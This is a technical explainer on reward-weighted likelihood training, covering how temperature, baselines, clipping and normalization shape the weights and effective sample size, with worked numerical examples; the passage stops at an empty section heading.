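# Temperature, clipping and normalization of reward weights in weighted likelihood training

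## What is reward-weighted likelihood training?

Reward-weighted likelihood training, or weighted likelihood training for short, is supervised learning in which each example has a weight that increases with its score, or reward. For a language model, the examples are prompts paired with responses, and the reward may come from a human rating, an automatic checker, or a second model that predicts what people prefer. The method lies between supervised fine-tuning, which weights all examples equally, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

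Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset of prompts x and responses y and adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the log-likelihood log π_θ(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response. (The symbol π stands for "policy", the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here an action is a response.) *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes explicit a factor that most accounts leave out: supervised fine-tuning puts a weight of exactly 1 on the gradient of every example. Weighted likelihood training replaces that 1 with a function f of the reward:

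$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i f(r_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The weights are plain numbers that the gradient does not pass through, so a program for supervised fine-tuning needs only one extra multiplication. A response with weight 3 contributes as much to the objective as three copies of it with weight 1. It follows that a model flexible enough to fit the weighted data exactly will end up at

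$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid x)\, f(r(x,y)),$$

where μ is the distribution that the responses came from. Choosing f (as long as it is never negative) therefore amounts to choosing which distribution to imitate. Because μ multiplies everything, a response that the data could never contain gets no probability, however good it might have been.

### Choices of f

Much of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour without new trials. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) allowed any f that is never negative and rises with the estimated value of the action. Setting f = 1 everywhere gives plain imitation. The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, usually the expected reward for that prompt, and setting f to 1 when A is positive and to 0 otherwise gives filtered imitation.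 In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) filtered on raw reward instead of advantage, dropping every document whose average reward fell below a threshold and training on the rest for several passes.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR), from Peters and Schaal (2007) in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, weights each example by its exponentiated reward, which is exp(r/β) in modern notation. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, uses the exponentiated advantage, exp(A/β). The weights are very unequal when the temperature β is low and all close to 1 when it is high.

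The weight can also be linear in the reward. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the log-likelihood of whole conversations by the reward itself, and justifies this with a lower bound on the expected reward. The expected reward of a new policy π equals the average of r times the ratio π/μ over data from the old policy μ. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, replacing the ratio with 1 + log(π/μ) cannot raise that average, provided r is never negative. The result is the reward-weighted log-likelihood plus a constant. The bound is exact when the new policy equals the old one, but Mukherjee and colleagues expect it to be loose in practice. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Supervised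 fine-tuning on the correct answers then maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, and the bound loosens as the model drifts from the one that supplied the data.

Linear weights become riskier when the advantage replaces the reward, because some of them are then negative. Training with a negative weight lowers a response's probability, and the log-likelihood falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The lower bound also fails for negative weights. Mukherjee and colleagues, who also tried standardized rewards, could only bound the error by a term that grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities. Linear advantage weights are still the standard form in reinforcement learning proper, where the responses come from the current model. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining of language models and their later reinforcement learning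 as maximizing the same log-likelihood with different weights. It applies the idea to image generators, reweighting their pretraining loss by the advantage.

All the worked examples that follow use one batch of eight responses to the same prompt, with rewards 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean reward is 2.

| Choice of f | r = 0 (one response) | r = 1 (two) | r = 2 (two) | r = 3 (two) | r = 4 (one) | Best response's share of total weight |
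|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Filter: reward above the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Linear in reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| Linear in advantage | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | none (weights sum to 0) |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 | 47% |

The exponential weights add up to 116. The best response accounts for 47% of that total, the two responses with reward 3 together account for another 35%, and the other five account for the remaining 18%. Three of the eight responses therefore have most of the weight in the gradient, and the effective sample size measures how much this reduces the number of examples that effectively contribute.

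### Why the exponential is standard

The usual argument for the exponential starts from a worry about straying too far from the data. Rewards and value estimates are reliable for responses like those already scored and much less so for unfamiliar ones, so it makes sense to seek a high reward while charging for distance. The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence, which says, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt, the problem is to maximize

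$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu),$$

and the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the data distribution tilted by exponential weights. The normalizer Z(x), the average of those weights over responses to the prompt, only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Supervised training with exponential weights moves the model toward the same distribution and needs only the responses in the dataset. The temperature β is therefore the amount of reward that offsets one nat of divergence. Peng and colleagues derive β as the multiplier on a constraint on the divergence, and Wang and colleagues interpret their own exponential weights the same way. Replacing KL divergence with a different measure of distance would lead to a different weight.

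A policy's score is its average reward minus β times its divergence from μ. In this example, β = 1 and μ gives each of the eight responses in the batch an equal probability. Plain imitation has an average reward of 2.00 and no divergence, so it scores 2.00. Always giving the best response raises the reward to 4.00, but its divergence is 2.08 nats, so it scores 1.92, slightly worse than imitation. The filter in the table has a reward of 3.33 and a divergence of 0.98 nats, so it scores 2.35. The exponential weights have a reward of 3.22 and a divergence of 0.55 nats, so they score 2.67, the highest score any policy on these eight responses can reach at β = 1. As β falls towards zero, the exponential weights approach the greedy limit of always giving the best response, which scores highest when divergence is barely penalized. As β grows without bound, they approach plain imitation.

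The argument assumes that r is a response's average reward, but a dataset often records a single noisy outcome instead. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with two slot machines. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second always pays 0.9, so the second is better, but two thirds of the recorded plays are on the first. Weighting each play by its exponentiated payout favours the first machine at every temperature, because its payouts of 1 receive more weight than the second machine's payouts of 0.9. The first machine's share of the total weight works out to at least about 58%, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero. This problem can arise when raters disagree with each other or luck affects the outcome, but not when a scorer always gives the same response the same score.

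### From robot arms to language models

Peters and Schaal developed reward-weighted regression to control robot arms, and tested it on simulated arms with three and seven joints. They built on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton, which treated rewards as if they were probabilities and so needed them to be positive. Taking the exponential of each reward makes it positive and preserves the rewards' order. Peters and Schaal also let the algorithm adjust the steepness of the exponential as it learned, which made it converge four times as fast on a one-dimensional example. In 2010, Peters, Mülling and Altün derived a similar rule, relative entropy policy search, from an explicit limit on divergence.

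The method did not transfer easily to neural networks. On a benchmark with a simulated four-legged walker, Peng and colleagues measured a final return of 181 for reward-weighted regression and 5,067 for their own version. Theirs subtracted a baseline and reused data from earlier rounds of training, the two changes that mattered most in their ablations. It also capped the largest weights and held β fixed, where earlier methods had adapted it. Offline reinforcement learning soon adopted the exponential weight. For example, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) first learn the value of each recorded action without evaluating actions outside the data, then fit a policy by advantage-weighted imitation.

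In 2023, Korbak and colleagues brought both regressions to language model pretraining, where the model learns from raw text. They trained networks of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens (word pieces), scored every sentence or line of code, and compared RWR and AWR with plain likelihood and with filtering. For AWR, they added a small output layer to predict the baseline at each token. Later work has mostly moved to fine-tuning. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a small model on several responses to each prompt and divides each exponential weight by the sum over the group, as Peters and Schaal had done over their samples. On the batch of eight, this turns a weight of 54.6 into 0.47. The division preserves the ratios between weights within a prompt and gives every prompt the same total weight.

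### The four settings

Four settings determine an example's weight. The temperature β divides the reward or advantage before exponentiation. The baseline is the value subtracted from the reward, and Peng and colleagues estimate it with a separate network. Rescaling typically divides the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch. Clipping reduces any weight above a cap, ω_max, to the cap.

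Rescaling helps because the exponential is sensitive to the units of the scores. Scores from 0 to 100 give very different weights from the same scores divided by 100, unless β changes to match. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) lists several rescaling methods in use, including dividing by a running average, normalizing with a softmax, and standardizing the output of the network that estimates values. Peng and colleagues also clipped the weights at 20, because they found that weights occasionally became large enough to make the gradients explode. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which applies the method of Kostrikov and colleagues to health insurance approvals, clips them at 100 to prevent numerical overflow.

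Papers use the symbol β in opposite ways. Peng et al., Wang et al. and Korbak et al. divide by it, while Kostrikov et al. and the insurance study multiply by it and call it an inverse temperature. Raising β therefore moves training towards imitation in the first group and towards the highest reward in the second. The symbol τ is also used both ways, since the distillation study divides by it and Peters and Schaal multiplied by it. Below, β is always the divisor, so a published multiplier of 10 appears as β = 0.1.

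Working code applies the settings in a fixed order. In the AWR implementation of d3rlpy, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, the program subtracts the baseline, standardizes the resulting advantages over the batch, divides by β, exponentiates, and applies the cap last:

$$w_i = \min\!\left\{\exp\!\left(\frac{(r_i - b_i) - m}{s\,\beta}\right),\; \omega_{\max}\right\}$$

Here b_i is the baseline for example i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. The code also adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. The library's defaults are β = 1 and a cap of 20. Peng and colleagues used the same cap with β = 0.05, but the algorithm printed in their paper doesn't standardize the advantages. The library's β is therefore measured in standard deviations and the paper's in raw reward, so the two values can't be compared directly.

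The order also determines whether the cap has any effect. With β = 1 and a cap of 20, exponentiating the raw rewards of the eight responses gives three weights above the cap (54.6, 20.1 and 20.1). Subtracting the mean reward of 2 before exponentiating lowers the largest weight to 7.4, and also dividing by the standard deviation lowers it to 5.1, so the cap has no effect in either case.

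## Why does a low temperature leave only a few effective examples?

If one weight in a batch is far larger than the others, the weighted gradient is close to that example's gradient, and the model learns the example's accidental features, such as an odd phrase or a lucky guess, along with its good ones. The effective sample size (ESS) expresses this concentration of weight as a number of examples.

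### From noise to a count of examples

Let g_i be the gradient of example i's log-likelihood. The weighted average over a batch of n examples is

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose that the examples are independent, that their gradients all have the same variance v, and that the weights are fixed numbers. Multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add, so

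$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = v\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = \frac{v}{\mathrm{ESS}}, \qquad \mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

An unweighted average of n examples has variance v/n, so a weighted batch is as noisy as an unweighted batch of ESS examples. Owen (2018) gives this derivation in *Monte Carlo*, in lectures on importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. ESS is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change ESS, so for responses to a single prompt, using the reward or the advantage in the exponent gives the same ESS.

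For the batch of eight at β = 1, the weights add up to 116 and their squares to 3,913, and 116² / 3,913 = 3.4. Other temperatures give:

| β | ESS (out of 8) | Best response's share of the weight | Gradient noise, relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| very high | 8.0 | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 28% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 47% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 76% | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 96% | 2.7 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the gradient, which grows as the square root of 8/ESS. ESS falls quickly as β decreases because two responses one reward point apart have weights in the ratio exp(1/β), and halving β squares that ratio. The ratio is 1.6 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 0.25, where even the two next-best responses contribute little.

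Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, use the same formula in reinforcement learning for language models and treat ESS as the true batch size. To correct for stale data, they weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older model that generated it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using responses up to ten updates old. ESS shrank first, then the divergence between the two models spiked, and reward and validation accuracy fell sharply. As part of their remedy, they scale the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of ESS to batch size, so that a noisy batch changes the model less. *PipelineRL* (2025) also warns that a small ESS may destabilize this kind of learning.

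Importance ratios become more unequal as the model drifts, which makes the updates noisier and can cause more drift. A low temperature also makes the gradient noisy, but it should not start this feedback loop if the reward weights are computed once from a fixed reward, because they then don't change during training.

### Rewards on a bell curve

With many responses per prompt, the link between temperature and ESS has a simple form if the rewards follow a normal distribution. Let their mean be m and their standard deviation σ. The average of exp(tr) over a normal distribution is exp(tm + t²σ²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives the mean weight, and t = 2/β gives the mean squared weight, so in a large sample

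$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{\exp(2m/\beta + \sigma^2/\beta^2)}{\exp(2m/\beta + 2\sigma^2/\beta^2)} = \exp(-\sigma^2/\beta^2).$$

The mean cancels, and only the ratio of β to σ matters.

The exponential weights also turn the reward distribution into another normal distribution, with the same spread and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. That shift is the gain in average reward for a model that fits the weighted data exactly. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal spread is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²). (The weight depends on a response only through its reward, so this is also the divergence between the two distributions over responses.) It follows that

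$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = \exp(-2\,\mathrm{KL}).$$

| β/σ | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | ESS/n | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5σ | 0.125 | 78% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2σ | 2 | 1.8% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 4σ | 8 | 0.00001% | 3,000 |

Halving β doubles the gain, quadruples the divergence and raises the ESS fraction to the fourth power. A gain of one standard deviation leaves an ESS of 37% of the data, so a gain of two standard deviations leaves less than 2%.

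### When the sample is too small to contain the tail

For the batch of eight, the formula's predictions are much too low at small β. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the formula predicts an ESS of 5.5 at β = 2, 1.8 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.5. The actual values are 5.9, 3.4 and 1.7. The last prediction is impossible, since ESS can't be less than 1.

The mismatch comes from high-reward responses that the batch doesn't contain. In the bell-curve calculation, the mean squared weight comes mostly from rewards around 2σ²/β above the average. At β = σ/2 that is four standard deviations, and only about one response in 32,000 scores that high. A batch of 1,000 usually has none, so the sum of its squared weights is too small and the ESS computed from it is higher than the true figure.

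Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, measured this error for the same kind of shift, between two normal distributions of equal spread, with sample sizes of 4, 16 and 256. They compared the usual formula with the true ESS, which is the number of direct samples from the target that would estimate its mean with the same variance as the weighted sample. The formula was too high in every case, and the gap widened as the shift grew to three standard deviations, which corresponds to β = σ/3. When the distributions differed in spread instead, the formula was sometimes too low.

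Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a more extreme example in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. In terms of responses, suppose that 10,000 are equally likely, of which 9,999 are equally good and one is so much better that the reweighted distribution should give it just over half the probability. A sample of 100 will almost certainly miss that response. All 100 weights are then equal and the ESS is 100, its maximum, even though the model isn't trained on the response it should give about half the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis devised the example as a warning about their own diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total, which they would like to be below about 1% and which fails here in the same way as ESS.

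Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution the samples came from. With appreciably more samples, the reweighted average of any reasonably behaved quantity is close to its true value, but with appreciably fewer, the averages of some quantities are very likely to be wrong. The lower limit is plausible because the most extreme weighting of n responses puts all the weight on one, which is ln n nats away from equal weights. Eight responses can therefore support a shift of at most ln 8 = 2.08 nats, whatever the temperature, and a target 8 nats away needs about 3,000 responses.

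The threshold of exp(KL) responses is approximate, and its uncertainty depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies under the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bounds with a term for this variation. For normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation of the log weight is σ/β. At β = σ/2, this standard deviation and the divergence both equal 2, so the threshold lies somewhere between exp(0) and exp(4), or 1 and 55 responses. The guaranteed bound is even looser. Owen calculates that applying the theorem literally requires 6.55 trillion times exp(KL) samples for 95% confidence. The result is best read as a rule for how the required number of samples grows with the divergence.

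An argument based on variance gives a larger required sample size. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), reweighting is guaranteed to be accurate once n is well above the ratio of the mean squared weight to the squared mean weight. For normally distributed rewards, that ratio is exp(2 KL), or about 9 million at β = σ/4, where exp(KL) is 3,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the variance a poor guide here because it depends on huge weights so rare that a typical sample contains none. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) therefore offers another ESS, which divides n by the exponential of the weights' divergence from equality. For the batch of eight, this ESS is 4.6 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 0.25, compared with 3.4 and 1.1 by the usual formula.

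In weighted likelihood training, the requirement applies to each prompt separately, and datasets often have only a handful of responses per prompt. The requirement may be less severe than it seems, because a model also learns across prompts and may pick up from thousands of them what good responses have in common. The theorem doesn't cover that kind of generalization, so a model trained on eight responses per prompt may still improve by more than 2.08 nats.

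Even a large sample can contain few effective examples if the target distribution is far enough from the one sampled. Owen describes an attempt to estimate the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days by simulating 10,000 projects with every task lengthened and then reweighting them. The ESS was 4.9, and one simulated project had 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that most affected the finishing date, and running 200,000 simulations, raised the ESS to 7,470. The equivalent in training would be to collect responses from a better model, so that the samples start closer to the target.

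### Pass-or-fail rewards

The picture is much milder when an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the share of responses that pass, and let k = exp(1/β) be the weight of a pass relative to a fail. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = \frac{(pk + 1 - p)^2}{pk^2 + 1 - p}.$$

As β falls, k grows without limit and the fraction falls towards p, but never below it. With a pass rate of 25%, ESS/n is 79% at β = 1, 47% at β = 0.5 and 28% at β = 0.25, and it approaches 25% as β falls further. All the correct responses have the same weight, so the total weight ends up spread evenly over them instead of concentrated on a few. The KL divergence also levels off, at ln(1/p), so exp(KL) levels off at 1/p. This is the average number of attempts needed to get one success, and about the smallest number of samples one could hope to learn from.

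A hard task can still make ESS small. With a pass rate of 1%, 100 responses contain one success on average, and changing the temperature cannot add another. ESS cannot fall below the number of examples tied for the highest reward, which is one in the batch of eight. Small differences in reward can break these ties. If the reward also includes a bonus of up to 0.1 for brevity, then at β = 0.02 the shortest correct response can have 148 times the weight of the longest, and the weight can again concentrate on a single example.

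### An experiment with weights raised to a power

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, varied how unequal the weights were on otherwise identical data. The task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, using 25,000 recorded steps. They raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaled the results to average 1. For exponential weights this would be the same as changing the temperature, because exp(A/β) to the power 0.2 equals exp(A/(5β)). The table shows medians for ESS and the largest weight, and average changes in return, over 100 datasets after 200 rounds of fitting.

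| Power | Equivalent change in β, for exponential weights | ESS/n | Largest weight | Return, compared with no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 times higher | 0.784 | 2.49 | +4.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 times higher | 0.536 | 6.88 | +6.14 |
| 1 | none | 0.014 | 147 | −16.34 |

The best of these settings reduced the effective sample size by almost half. Moderately unequal weights helped more than their added noise hurt, but the full weights performed much worse than no weights.

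These occupancy weights measure how much more often a situation would arise under the current policy than in the recorded data. They multiply the squared errors of a value estimate, whereas reward weights multiply a log-likelihood. Noise may also not fully explain the fall. Each round of fitting starts from the previous round's estimate, and van der Laan and Kallus found that this repetition could amplify errors in most of the fits at power 1 and in some at power 0.5. Fitting a language model to fixed targets has no such loop, so I expect the same ESS to do less damage there.

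A low fraction does not always prevent good results. In a much smaller problem with ten states, van der Laan and Kallus had 20,000 recorded steps and a median ESS/n of 0.013 at full power. Still, 86% of runs ended with an accurate value estimate, compared with 99.7% at a power of 0.2. A fraction of 0.013 leaves 260 effective examples, which is plenty for ten states. In the pole-balancing task, a fraction of 0.014 left 350 effective examples for a model with 64 adjustable coefficients.

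There is also some evidence from a deployed system, the Microsoft Virtual Agent, that ESS can be recovered without losing much reward. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, routinely checked ESS when training the agent on logs of its past decisions. Penalizing departures from the policy that had produced the logs, as a higher β does, raised ESS as much as fivefold with little effect on the average reward, and also reduced overfitting. Their weights were again ratios of new to old probabilities.

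### What ESS leaves out

The derivation assumed gradients of equal variance, but real gradients differ greatly in size. A response the model already produces with near certainty has a tiny gradient, so a large weight on it adds little noise. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being averaged, here the gradient, before computing ESS. If the best of the eight responses had a gradient one tenth as long as the others, its effective weight at β = 1 would fall from 54.6 to 5.5, and the ESS would rise from 3.4 to 4.6. The ESS falls when the example with the largest weight also has the longest gradient, which seems likely when the best response is one the model would rarely have written.

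ESS depends only on the weights, so it doesn't account for near-duplicates, and ten copies of one response count as ten examples. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that weighting within small batches is biased and noisier, and proposes drawing examples in proportion to their weights and then training on them without weights. Every batch then has a perfect ESS, but at a low temperature it may contain the same few examples many times. Elvira and colleagues point out this flaw for resampling in general. Responses to the same prompt are a milder case of duplication. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves for ordinary reinforcement learning that, with a fixed total number of responses, the gradient is least noisy with one response per prompt. In its measurements, eight responses per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one.

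ESS for a batch also describes only one step. Suppose a run takes 1,000 steps, each on eight responses to a new prompt, with the weights normalized within the prompt. Even at β = 0.25, the run learns from about 1,100 effective examples in all, and much of the noise averages out because each step moves the model only slightly. Small batches can also hide how uneven the weights are. ESS in a batch of eight can't be less than 12.5% of the batch, so if the weights are not normalized within each batch, batch ESS can look tolerable while a few examples dominate the whole dataset.

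Finally, a high ESS does not show that the rewards are right, and errors in them matter more when the ESS is low. A reward that is too high by δ multiplies the example's weight by exp(δ/β). An error of one point multiplies it by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) weights whole recorded episodes by exponentiated return. It gives a bound on how far the weighted average of the recorded returns can be from the true performance of the reweighted behaviour. This is the standard bound for an average of n outcomes, with ESS in place of n. The bound fails when chance affects the returns, because the weights then favour lucky episodes, as in the slot-machine example.

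### Repeated passes and memorization

Noise averages out over many fresh examples, but supervised training often goes through the same dataset several times. If the weights average 1 and ESS is 2% of the dataset, the examples with most of the weight have weights of around 50. Over ten passes, each of them counts as much as an example with weight 1 would over 500 passes, while the rest have little effect. The model then memorizes the exact wording of these few examples, and its loss on the training data keeps falling after its loss on held-out data has begun to rise.

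*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that advantage-weighted regression overfit severely at β = 1/3, based on the gap between training and validation loss. The task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a large maze, using the smallest dataset tested (100,000 recorded steps). A method that maximizes the estimated value directly, with an unweighted imitation term to keep it near the data, did not overfit in this way. The paper attributes the difference to the small number of effective examples in advantage-weighted regression, noting that a single step with a weight of e¹⁰ can dominate others with weights of e².

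The same paper describes how the weights could stop affecting the final model. All exponential weights are positive, so training pushes up the probability of every recorded action, including the bad ones. Actions recorded in the same situation normally compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1. But if each situation occurs only once in the data, and the network is flexible enough to treat every situation separately, the recorded action has no competitor. For a language model trained on one response per prompt, the best fit gives that response a probability of 1 whether its weight is 50 or 0.02, and the weight only affects how soon the model gets there. Enough passes would turn weighted training into plain imitation of the whole dataset, with the high-reward examples memorized first. Several responses per prompt prevent this, since a perfect fit must then divide the probability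 among them in proportion to their weights.

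## What does subtracting a baseline change?

With exponential weights, subtracting the same baseline from every reward only multiplies all the weights by the same constant, but using a separate baseline for each prompt changes how much each prompt contributes to training. With linear weights, subtracting a baseline usually makes the gradient less noisy if the responses come from the current model, but on a fixed dataset it changes the objective.

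### The same baseline for every example

Subtracting a constant b from every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, because exp((r − b)/β) equals exp(−b/β) times exp(r/β). The ESS and each example's share of the weight therefore stay the same. In the batch of eight at β = 1, subtracting the mean reward of 2 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 7.4. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, mostly cancels this scaling because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Peng and colleagues trained AWR using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not cancel it.

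The factor still matters if the weights are capped, because it determines which weights exceed the cap. It also changes the balance between the weighted likelihood and any other term in the loss, such as a penalty on divergence from an earlier model. Subtracting a baseline can also prevent numerical overflow. The 32-bit numbers common in neural network code overflow at about exp(88.7), and at β = 0.05 a reward of 4.5 gives a weight of exp(90).

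### A separate baseline for each prompt

Suppose a dataset has two responses to an easy prompt, with rewards 0.9 and 0.7, and two to a hard prompt, with rewards 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the exponential weights at β = 0.1, with and without subtracting each prompt's mean reward (0.8 and 0.2).

| Response | Reward | Weight, no baseline | Share of total | Weight, prompt mean subtracted | Share of total |
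|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 0.9 | 8,103 | 87.9% | 2.72 | 44% |
| Easy prompt, worse | 0.7 | 1,097 | 11.9% | 0.37 | 6% |
| Hard prompt, better | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.2% | 2.72 | 44% |
| Hard prompt, worse | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.37 | 6% |

Without a baseline, the easy prompt gets 99.8% of the weight, and its worse response has 55 times the weight of the better response to the hard prompt. With the baselines, each prompt gets half the weight, and the ESS rises from 1.3 to 2.5 out of 4. Within each prompt, the better response has 7.4 times the weight of the worse one, with or without the baselines. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.5 from all four rewards would leave the easy prompt's share at 99.8%.

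A model that could fit the weighted data exactly would give the better response to each prompt a probability of 88%, with or without a baseline. Real models have limited capacity and training time, and without a baseline this one would use nearly all of both on the easy prompt. Users choose the prompts, so the model also has to handle hard ones.

Without a baseline, the division of weight among prompts can also be arbitrary. Many reward models are trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. These comparisons determine the differences in reward within a prompt but not the overall level, since adding 0.6 to the reward of every response to that prompt would leave every comparison unchanged. At β = 0.1, that offset multiplies the prompt's weights by about 403 unless a baseline removes it.

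Some methods use the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt as the baseline for each response. With n responses, this makes every advantage n/(n − 1) times as large as subtracting the mean of all n would. In an exponential weight, that is equivalent to multiplying β by (n − 1)/n. With eight responses, β = 1 becomes 0.875, which hardly matters, but with two responses β halves, and the ratio of 7.4 in the example becomes 55.

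If there is only one response per prompt, the expected reward has to be estimated another way, usually with a second network. An estimate that is too low by 0.1 multiplies the prompt's weight by 2.7 at β = 0.1. The baseline also matters more in this case. A model generalizes between similar prompts, so their responses compete with each other, and the baseline determines whether each response counts as better or worse than expected. Robot control usually provides only one action per state, because a robot rarely returns to exactly the same state.

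### The mean and the exact normalizer

Subtracting the mean gave the two prompts equal weight only because their rewards were equally spread out. The baseline that always equalizes prompts is the normalizer Z(x), converted into units of reward:

$$\beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\big]$$

Subtracting this inside the exponential divides each weight by Z(x), so the weights for every prompt average 1. For the batch of eight at β = 1 it is 2.67, compared with a mean reward of 2. (This is also the best possible score found earlier for this batch.) If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ,

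$$\beta \log Z(x) = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The mean baseline is therefore too low by σ²/(2β), and the prompt's weights average exp(σ²/(2β²)) instead of 1. At β = 0.1, the average weight is 1.1 for a prompt with σ = 0.05 and 7.4 for one with σ = 0.2. If both prompts have the same number of responses, the second gets 87% of their combined weight. This imbalance shrinks as β increases.

Pass-or-fail rewards show a similar pattern. At β = 0.2 with a mean baseline, the average weight is 9.5 for a prompt with a pass rate of 10%, 6.1 at 50%, 1.5 at 90%, and exactly 1 when all responses pass or all fail. Prompts with occasional successes therefore get the most training. The lower weight on prompts whose responses all score the same isn't clearly a fault, since there is little to gain from choosing between equally good responses. But the extra weight on the other prompts falls mostly on their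 few best responses, which lowers the ESS.

*AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether including the normalizer helps. The method uses exponential advantage weights to train a robot controller on recorded data, then continues training as the robot gathers new experience. The table shows success rates on three simulated tasks for a five-fingered hand.

| Task | Dividing by an estimate of Z | Leaving Z out |
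|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 84% | 98% |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% |
| Moving a ball to a target | 0% | 54% |

Nair and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out Z. First, Z changes only the relative weight of different states, not of different actions in the same state. The states in the data already differ from those the trained robot will meet, so preserving their exact proportions is of limited use, and moderate changes in them should have little effect on a flexible enough model. Second, a poor estimate of Z adds variance, much as very unequal importance weights do.

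The second reason probably explains most of the failures in the table. Nair and colleagues estimated Z from ten sampled actions per state. For normally distributed advantages, the standard error of this estimate is 41% of Z when β = σ and 230% when β = σ/2. The mean is much easier to estimate. With ten samples and β = σ/2, a typical error in the mean changes the weights by a factor of 1.9. They also sampled the actions from the current policy, although the formula uses an average over the policy that produced the data. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a badly estimated normalizer, but provides little evidence about an accurate one.

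Language models can produce many responses to the same prompt, which makes the normalizer less of a problem. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. It divides each exponential weight by the sum of the weights for all responses to the same prompt, as in the distillation study described earlier. This amounts to estimating the normalizer Z from those same responses, so no separate estimate can distort the balance between prompts.

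### What robot control experiments show

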